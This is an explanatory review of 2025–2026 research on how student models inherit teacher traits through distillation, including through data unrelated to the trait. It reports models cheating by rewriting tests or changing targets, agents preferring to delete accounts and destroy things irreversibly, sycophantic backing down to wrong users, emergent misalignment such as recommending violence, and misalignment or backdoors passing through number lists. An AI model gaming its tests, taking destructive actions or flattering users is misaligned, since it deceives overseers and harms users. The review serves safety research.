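A student model can also pick up its teacher's dispositions, such as how readily it gives in to a user who is wrong, cheats on a test or accepts a risk to other people. In some experiments, the student copies behaviour that is visible in the training data, which a developer could in principle find by reading the data. In others, the data show no such behaviour, but the student still changes how it answers questions unrelated to the data. A developer can detect that change only by testing the student.

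The experiments below used ordinary training material, such as worked solutions, code and ranked pairs of answers. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass between models even through number sequences.

### Reward hacking in 1.2% of the data

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small experiment to detect it, using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that every answer passes. The researchers also checked each solution against the original puzzle,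 so they could detect cheating exactly.

The researchers collected about 16,000 worked attempts from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept those attempts because they passed too. The cheating attempts made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

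Student models almost never cheated after fine-tuning on this data. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded them for passing the test. Cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that those few examples caused the cheating.

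This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts. A check on 100 problems would probably miss this, but with 32 attempts per training step, the model would cheat about three times in the first 100 steps. Cheating always earns full reward, while honest attempts at hard puzzles often earn nothing, so cheating becomes more common.

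Some models were less affected, with Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheating at all and Llama-3.2-3B cheating less than 20% of the time. In a separate test with datasets of 2,000 examples, however, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time when cheating examples made up at least 5% of the data.

The students seem to have learned a specific way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, one of two models that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. But cheating also spread in a different form to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the models wrote code that simply returned the answers expected by the tests they could see. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. Much of this spread probably came from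 reinforcement learning, because penalising cheating at that stage cut the share to as little as 15%.

### How narrow training spreads

The spread to HumanEval stayed within programming, but in emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding examples whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

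This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent the answers seem to imply, as well as from the code itself.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) proposes that misbehavior spreads because misbehaving everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find than misbehaving only in the narrow setting, although a model can learn to do the latter. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the effect. The spread also varies by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the narrow training, help predict how misaligned its answer will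 be afterwards.

A teacher model fine-tuned on flawed data may have faults well outside the subject of that data, and its student models could inherit them.

### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such faults pass from a teacher model to a student model. The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice or sports summaries. The student started from the same model without the harmful training, and learned from the teacher on 240 varied, harmless prompts. The researchers compared three training methods: ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers; off-policy distillation, which used the teacher's full probabilities for those answers; and on-policy distillation,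 in which the teacher scored the student's own answers.

For the two methods that used the teacher's text, another model first removed harmful or incoherent answers. The table gives the share of each model's answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over 12 combinations of subject and task.

| Model | Teacher | Student: fine-tuning on text | Student: off-policy | Student: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
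| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

Both forms of distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning on text did. This is unsurprising for off-policy distillation, because full probabilities contain more information about the teacher than a sample of its text. The on-policy result is more surprising, because the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. One possible explanation is that the student occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher's scores reinforced it. Askin and colleagues tested this by removing such answers before the student trained on them, but the result barely changed (for Llama, 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it).

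They also separated the effect of the teacher's probabilities from that of the text. In one off-policy test with Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities for text written by a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student then gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions. When the two models swapped roles, it did so for 5%. The student's pattern of misbehaviour therefore came from the model that supplied the probabilities.

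The text still affected how much misalignment the students acquired. In a test with four Llama teachers, replacing the varied prompts with mathematics problems cut the students' misalignment from 58–72%, depending on the method, to about 25–32%, although there were six times as many training examples. That is still well above the original model's 6.7%. With off-policy distillation, students gave misaligned answers 22% of the time even when the text consisted of the mathematics dataset's own reference solutions.

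### Correct science answers from three teachers

In those experiments, teacher and student started from the same weights, which tends to make transfer easier. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used students built on different base models from the teacher's and trained them only on correct answers.

The researchers began with three versions of Qwen3-32B: the original, one trained to accept harm and one trained to avoid it. They trained the two altered versions on 22 unfinished sentences about decisions, such as whether to keep a system online when doing so would delay a safety patch. The version trained to accept harm learned to keep the system online, and the other learned to take it offline. As a control, the researchers trained a fourth version in the same format on neutral choices, such as whether to record distances in metres or feet, and its attitude to harm did not change significantly.

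All four versions then answered questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained a separate student on the correct answers from each of the first three versions. The students were therefore trained on the same questions, and their data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation chooses between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

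| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% |

All three students ranked in the same order as their teachers. Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds for Qwen2.5-7B and Granite. Each time, the gap between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers was 17–28 percentage points, compared with 31 points between the teachers themselves.

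However, Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than they had before any training, though less often than students of the original teacher did. Some of the caution that students learned from the harm-avoiding teacher was also indiscriminate. In scenarios where only property was at risk, Granite pursued its objective 95% of the time before training and 82% afterwards.

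The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral-Small, and Granite showed almost no difference between those teachers. The students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests followed no consistent pattern. The altered teachers didn't differ significantly from the originals in their own willingness to comply, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a habit of refusing such requests would transfer.

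With on-policy distillation, the gap between students of the two altered teachers was only 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite. Askin and colleagues found the opposite, that on-policy distillation passed on more than fine-tuning on text did. The experiments used different base models, traits and prompts, so neither ranking is likely to hold generally.

### Separating a trait from a side effect of training

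Students of the original, unaltered teacher in the table also changed. Distillation can shift behaviour for reasons unrelated to the trait under study, so an experiment needs a control that measures this shift.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained a teacher model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account instead of suspending it. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as generating reports, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. On 100 ambiguous tasks, student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

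The control teacher had trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions. Its students chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time, apparently because they had learned to commit to an action immediately. When agents could investigate before acting, this side effect nearly disappeared, but the trait remained.

| Model | Destructive action first, single step | Destructive action first, after a chance to investigate |
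|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Student of control teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Student of destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% |

The size of the effect varied widely. In the single-step test, three students trained with different random seeds chose destruction first 9%, 38% and 60% of the time, so a developer who tested only one could badly misjudge the risk. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

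### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Developers also train models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that this can make a model sycophantic even if the answers look neutral.

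The study measured sycophancy with 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly at first. After each answer, the user objected, for example by saying that an expert disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage.

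In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected answer. The idea is that the student learns from the difference in quality. But the models differ in other ways too. DPO implicitly gives each answer y a reward, and if model C writes all the chosen answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

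log (C's probability of writing y) − log (R's probability of writing y).

This formula also applies to answers that never appear in the data. If C is more likely than R to back down under pressure, backing down gets a positive reward. Blank and colleagues therefore expected the student's sycophancy to depend on log(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two models' sycophancy rates. This value is zero when the two models are equally sycophantic. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which gives a value of about 3.1.

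They trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models, and this number explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Within a model family, larger models are often more sycophantic, so the number may partly reflect differences in size or ability. They ran a more direct test by swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the original pairs. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% when Qwen3-32B's answers were the chosen ones and 0.6% when they were the rejected ones.

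The student is very unlikely to have copied this behaviour from examples. Of the roughly 260,000 pairs, 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. Chosen answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so imitation alone should have made the student less sycophantic.

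The researchers also could not find a small set of examples responsible for the sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most suspicious based on the model's internal activations did not reduce it. Training on a random 75,000 pairs from the large-and-tiny-model set was enough to produce the full effect.

The training method and the mix of teachers mattered more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good and bad answers increased it at least as much as DPO. The increase was also smaller when GPT-4.1 selected the answers from a pool of 23 models, probably because no single sycophantic model wrote all the chosen ones.

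### Whether later training removes the shift

OLMo's sycophancy remained stable through its final stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That stage was not designed to reduce sycophancy, so the result is weak evidence that sycophancy would persist through training meant to remove it.

Tang and Yen tried to remove an inherited disposition. They gave students of the original and harm-accepting teachers additional DPO training on general safety preferences, which made all of them avoid harm more often. The gap between the two students shrank from 17 points to 7 for Granite, but only from 15 to 13 for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on safety examples instead reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in every student and sharply increased compliance with harmful requests.

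Askin and colleagues had more success at removing misalignment. When misaligned students learned from an aligned teacher, their misalignment fell almost to the original model's level, whichever distillation method the researchers used. But these students had become misaligned through direct training on harmful answers, so the test does not show whether inherited misalignment is equally easy to remove.

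All of these student models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the corrective training was brief compared with a large developer's. It is unclear whether full safety training would remove such shifts or only hide them from the usual tests.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Askin, Dang and Tang and their colleagues all deliberately altered their teacher models. The reward-hacking and sycophancy experiments used more realistic teachers, since nobody had trained o4-mini to cheat on the puzzles or Qwen3-32B to give in to users for the experiment. However, o4-mini's cheating was visible in the data, so sycophancy is the clearest case here of an ordinary teacher passing on a trait that isn't visible in its data.

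Tang and Yen's results are also weak evidence that ordinary differences between models pass to their students. Of their two unaltered teachers, Qwen3-32B avoided harm 51% of the time and Mistral-Small 37%. Students of the unaltered Qwen teacher avoided harm 14–19 percentage points more often than the corresponding students of the unaltered Mistral teacher. But the researchers matched the questions only within each teacher family, and the two teachers' answers also differ in style and length, so the comparison cannot show that the teachers' tendency to avoid harm was the cause.

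## Experiments in which data unrelated to a trait pass it on

In the best-known example of subliminal learning, a model that prefers owls passes this preference to another model through training data that contains only lists of numbers. Several groups have repeated the result, but the strength of the effect varies greatly with the trait, the model and the details of training.

### The owl experiment

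Cloud, Le and colleagues released the first study of the effect as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), which tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher sees a few numbers of up to three digits and continues the list with up to ten more.
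3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions that each require a one-word answer.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23–38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

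Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. After training on numbers, the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. A control student, also trained on numbers but whose teacher had no favourite, did so 12% of the time, so number training alone cannot explain the difference.

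The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, a misaligned teacher's student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. An article by Hughes, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its title from one such answer. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment through step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

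Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. If the numbers contained some overlooked reference to owls, a student built on a different base model should have learned from it too. It did not, which suggests that most of the signal works only on models closely related to the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) and others have since found transfer between unrelated models, though it was usually much weaker.

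### Repetitions and new kinds of data

The fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for GPT-4.1 is no longer available, so later studies mostly use smaller open models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) closely repeated the work of Cloud and colleagues in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the effect with animals in Qwen2.5-7B, then tried actors and politicians.

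Preferences for politicians passed to the student more strongly than preferences for animals. When the teacher was prompted to favour Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Training on the politician data also made Qwen less likely to refuse questions about politicians, which it had previously refused 20–25% of the time.

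For other traits, the effect was reversed, and students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher with a preference from those written by the control teacher. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier can miss patterns that a language model learns, but the result suggests that no particular number reveals the preference.

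Egan and colleagues extended the experiment to seven more tasks. Five were lists of words (colours, first names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals), and the other two were answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news articles. The lists of first names strongly passed on all nine animal preferences tested. The summaries passed on a love of whales almost every time but did not pass on a love of giraffes at all.

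First names are a less clean test than numbers because they can hint at the trait. A teacher model with a preference for lions often wrote "Lionel" and "Leo". The researchers used GPT-4.1 to remove lists with even subtle references to the animal, which cut the lion data from 24,857 lists to 5,590, but some hints may have remained.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference learned from numbers can affect pictures. A model that had learned such a preference served as the part of an image generator that interprets prompts. The generator then drew the preferred animal more often, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over.

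### Preferences that spread to related answers

A student may also acquire a preference close to its teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, with 30 possible answers in each category. For every answer, they measured

gain = log (probability after training / probability before training),

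averaged over ten questions. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald".

The teacher's favourite answer gained more than any other in 25% of 900 tests, compared with about 3% expected if the gains were random. The effect is real but imprecise, since a different answer gained more in the other 75%. A developer who checked only for the teacher's exact trait could miss much of the change.

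### Sycophancy and destructive habits

Some researchers have tested traits that, unlike a favourite animal, could do harm. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements and another to correct them. They then trained copies of the second model on 100 to 8,000 sequences of random numbers generated by the sycophantic one. Sycophancy jumped to about 94% at around 250 sequences and stayed near that level with more.

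This is weak evidence for a general threshold. The researchers scored sycophancy with a small model that measures how similar two sentences are, which can rate "that is right" and "that is not right" as very similar. The student models also got worse on other measures, especially beyond 500 sequences, so general damage may explain part of the result with larger datasets.

The experiment by Dang and colleagues, in which student models learned a preference for destructive actions from plans for safe tasks, is more convincing because it had a matched control teacher. When the agents' actions took effect in a simulated system, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of the control teacher and 6.4% for the original model. The preference also passed between models with 32 billion weights, raising the rate of destructive first actions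 in the single-step test from 6.6% to 22.8%.

However, these plans are less clearly unrelated to the trait than numbers are. For the main 8-billion-weight model, the filter removed 39–84% of the destructive teacher's plans but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. The remaining plans covered fewer of the original tasks, so the students may have learned from what was missing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the habit still passed between the larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

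### When the effect disappears

A student may show its new preference only when the test resembles its training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. Each student was trained under one of three system prompts, none of which mentioned wolves, and tested under all three. The table shows how often the students named wolves, for the training setting that had the strongest effect when the training and test prompts matched.

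| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| An empty prompt | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

In every column, the student that named wolves most often was the one trained with the same prompt. A safety test with a different system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

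Vo and colleagues also found that a preference can persist through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and started a chain from each. Every later model was a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after one generation and 21.1% by the tenth, but in none of the base model's 300 answers. Without the default system prompt, owls never appeared in the tenth generation's answers, although its internal activations still showed a trace of the preference.

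This is some of the first evidence on whether such traits survive repeated distillation. The rate of decline may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers based on how much of their output passed the filter.

Nief and colleagues also argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the preference passed best with add-ons of intermediate size and did not pass when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect does not require LoRA. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different examples,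 full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

The earlier comparison used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every add-on, which put the smallest at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues instead chose the rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, excluding students whose answers became incoherent. Their figures show how strong the effect can get, so an ordinary developer would probably see a weaker one.

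Transmission still fails for some traits and models. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass. But Egan and colleagues passed on a love of giraffes through first names, so a trait that one kind of data does not pass on may still pass through another.

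A student can also change in ways that the usual test doesn't detect. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers, such as short stories. Using a more sensitive measure, Zhao and Zhong found shifts towards related answers in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's preference from datasets that had not visibly affected the student. They also found that changing how the student was trained could make the preference appear in the student. A dataset that is harmless to one student may therefore harm a student trained differently.

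### Whether animal preferences are a good guide to other traits

Researchers use favourite animals as test traits because they are easy to instil in a model and to count in its answers. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider these traits simplistic. A question about a favourite animal has no right answer, and ordinary training gives a model little reason to prefer pandas to owls, so a small influence can change its answer. Honesty and caution are probably harder to change, because developers train models for them directly.

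The teachers are also unusual, because a system prompt about owls gives the teacher an exaggerated preference, whereas the traits that worry developers usually come from training. Vo and colleagues note that *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found weaker transfer from fine-tuned teachers than from prompted ones. Even when Askin and colleagues used strongly misaligned teachers, the students were on average less misaligned than their teachers.

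The effect extends beyond simple preferences. The experiments with the misaligned teacher and the destructive agents are direct evidence of this, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors can also pass through unrelated data. The animal experiments help identify which conditions strengthen or weaken the effect, but their percentages are of little use in predicting how strongly a more serious trait would pass.

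The requirement that teacher and student share a base model is easier to apply to real development. A company that fine-tunes one version of a model on data from another version often meets this requirement, while a company that trains on a competitor's outputs usually does not. It is less clear what happens when the teacher's trait is mild and nobody introduced it deliberately. The sycophancy that OLMo acquired from neutral preference pairs is closer to this case than any of the experiments with numbers.

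## Studies of why unrelated data carry traits between related models

A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model can pick up the teacher's preference for owls because both models started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any input, even a meaningless one, tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. A short proof establishes this for one small training step. Researchers disagree about which parts of the data carry the preference, what the student learns from them, and which training settings the effect needs.

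### The shared-start theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved the theorem in the original owl study, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a simple form. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change D. For a given input, let J be the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights. It has one number per weight, which is how much the output rises when that weight rises by one unit. Then

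teacher's output − student's output ≈ J D.

To imitate the teacher, training shrinks the square of this gap. It moves each weight in proportion to the gap and to the output's sensitivity to that weight, so one step changes the student's weights by

step = η JᵀJ D,

where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J written as a column. The product of this step with D is η(J D)², and a square is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along D, whatever the input is about.

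Suppose a model has two weights, with J = (1, 2) and D = (1, 1). The gap is 1 + 2 = 3, and the step is proportional to (3, 6). If a trait's strength equals the first weight, the teacher has one unit more of the trait than the student, and the step raises the student's level too. If a trait's strength instead equals three times the first weight minus twice the second, the teacher again has one unit more (3 − 2), but the student's level falls, because it changes in proportion to 3 × 3 − 2 × 6 = −3. So the theorem shows that traits can transfer, but not that every trait will.

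To a first approximation, it does guarantee that a trait won't weaken if the teacher acquired that trait in a single small training step. D is then the direction that improves the trait's score fastest, so a step that moves along D cannot lower that score.

More varied inputs also help. If the student in the example trains on its one input until the outputs match, its weights move by (0.6, 1.2), and the second trait still falls. Adding another input with J = (2, 1) fixes this, because (1, 1) is the only change that matches the teacher on both inputs. Some weight changes don't affect the output on a given input. If D were (2, −1), the gap on the first input would be zero and the student would learn nothing from that input.

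Zhang and Chen tested how much it matters whether the training data reveal what changed in the teacher. They used small image classifiers that had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student from the same starting weights to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. With a narrow, simple network, the student confused the clothes at 41% of the teacher's rate. With convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion. A shared starting point is therefore not enough if the training data reveal too little of the teacher's change.

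### From one step to many

The proof covers only one training step, and real training takes hundreds or thousands. J changes as the weights change, so a later step could move the student away from the teacher.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started from the same random weights, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

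On 78% of steps, imitating the extra outputs also pushed the student towards recognising digits. The push was tiny. The cosine similarity between the direction of imitation and the direction that improves digit recognition averaged 0.008, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed the push from every step that had it, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the push caused the transfer, at least in this network.

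Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the push with a kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The student's update passes from the extra outputs through the network's shared layers to the digit outputs. The teacher's earlier training had passed through the same layers in the opposite direction, from the digit outputs to the extra ones. If the two models share their starting weights, these two effects mirror each other, and their product, like JᵀJ, can't push the student away from the teacher. In their version of the digit test, the student reached 75% accuracy with a shared start and 9.5% with a different one. When they froze the shared layers, nothing passed from the teacher to the student.

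Over many steps, the kernel calculation gains extra terms from the changing weights and other training examples. Li and colleagues argue that these terms average out while the aligned part accumulates. This fits the weak, persistent push that Kitkana and Arora measured, but Li and colleagues assume that the extra terms average out and do not prove it.

A similar pattern appears in language models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list of numbers by its preference gap:

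gap = log (probability with the owl prompt) − average log (probability with neutral prompts).

Lists written by the owl-prompted teacher must have a positive gap on average if the prompt affects them at all. A single list's gap barely predicted how one training step on that list would move the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of that rise comes from comparing ten group averages instead of 1,000 individual lists, because averaging reduces noise. In another test, Qwen students trained on lists with larger gaps also showed more of the trait, but the pattern was much weaker in Llama.

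### Which tokens carry the preference

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some number tokens are entangled with animal names. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal activations with a direction for that token. The model may have only a few thousand activations for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so the directions must overlap.

Suppose the direction for "owl" is (1, 0) and the direction for "087" happens to be (0.6, 0.8). A prompt that shifts the teacher's activations by one unit towards "owl" raises the score of "087" by 0.6, which makes it about 1.8 times as likely compared with a token whose score did not change. The teacher then writes "087" more often. A student that learns to write "087" more often shifts its own activations towards "087", which also raises the score of "owl".

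Entanglement probably exists, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still passed between models after they removed the entangled tokens from the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* adds that a student with a preference for cats never gives "cat" as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word more likely, it should appear in those answers too.

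Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of traits to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. In most positions, the earlier text largely determines what comes next. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) explain in *Subliminal Steering* that where several continuations are about equally plausible, a slight influence from the prompt can determine which one the model writes. Divergence tokens make up a small fraction of the data, but when Schrodi and colleagues excluded them from training, the transfer disappeared.

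The signal seems to depend on context more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a small model, 40–92% of the effect survived, compared with only 5–36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. Earlier studies of models trained to follow instructions had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. Counting how often each number appears might therefore reveal a preference in data from some small models, but it is unlikely to be a reliable check for larger ones.

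### Steering vectors

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain how a student trained on it comes to prefer owls. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so there is no D for the student to approach.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. A small change in weights can have the same effect, so the student model can learn the vector from numbers generated by the teacher model.

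The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and trained each student on 10,000 samples with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on. They calculated a teacher vector, the average difference in activations between the model with the trait prompt and the model with a neutral prompt. They also calculated a student vector, the average difference between the trained student and the original model. The two vectors became more aligned during training, while students trained on ordinary numbers showed little alignment. The researchers then added or removed each vector to test whether it was necessary and sufficient for the trait.

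| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | The student acquires almost none of the trait |
| Add the teacher vector to a model with no trait prompt while it writes numbers | The student acquires the trait |
| Reset the trained student's activations along the student vector | More than half of the trait disappears |
| Add the student vector to the original model | The model shows the trait without any fine-tuning |

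The vectors explain most of the effect, but in Qwen neither test of the student vector accounted for all of it.

This account also predicts which preferences will pass to the student. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly the teacher vector could make the original Qwen model prefer the animal, then trained students on numbers as usual. The vector's effect had a correlation of 0.75 with the students' preference for the animal. The raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog vectors had no effect on the original model, which would explain why those preferences did not pass. The peacock vector worked well, but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

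Tang and colleagues found that the effect of the vector also predicted transfer in Pythia, but this link disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher itself preferred the animal. A simple test of the teacher's preference might therefore predict transfer just as well.

Student models can even learn random steering vectors, which have no meaning. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour in several ways. The cat vector, for example, makes a model talk about cats and slightly alters which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the talk of cats from the data but leaves the altered number choices. A student that learns the vector in order to predict the numbers also acquires the preference for cats.

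Morgulis and Hewitt found further support by steering their teachers with a vector instead of a prompt. The student's activations shifted in the vector's direction, mostly in the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher. This method passed preferences on more strongly than prompts did in all four models tested. It also slightly raised the probability that students assigned to whole statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple".

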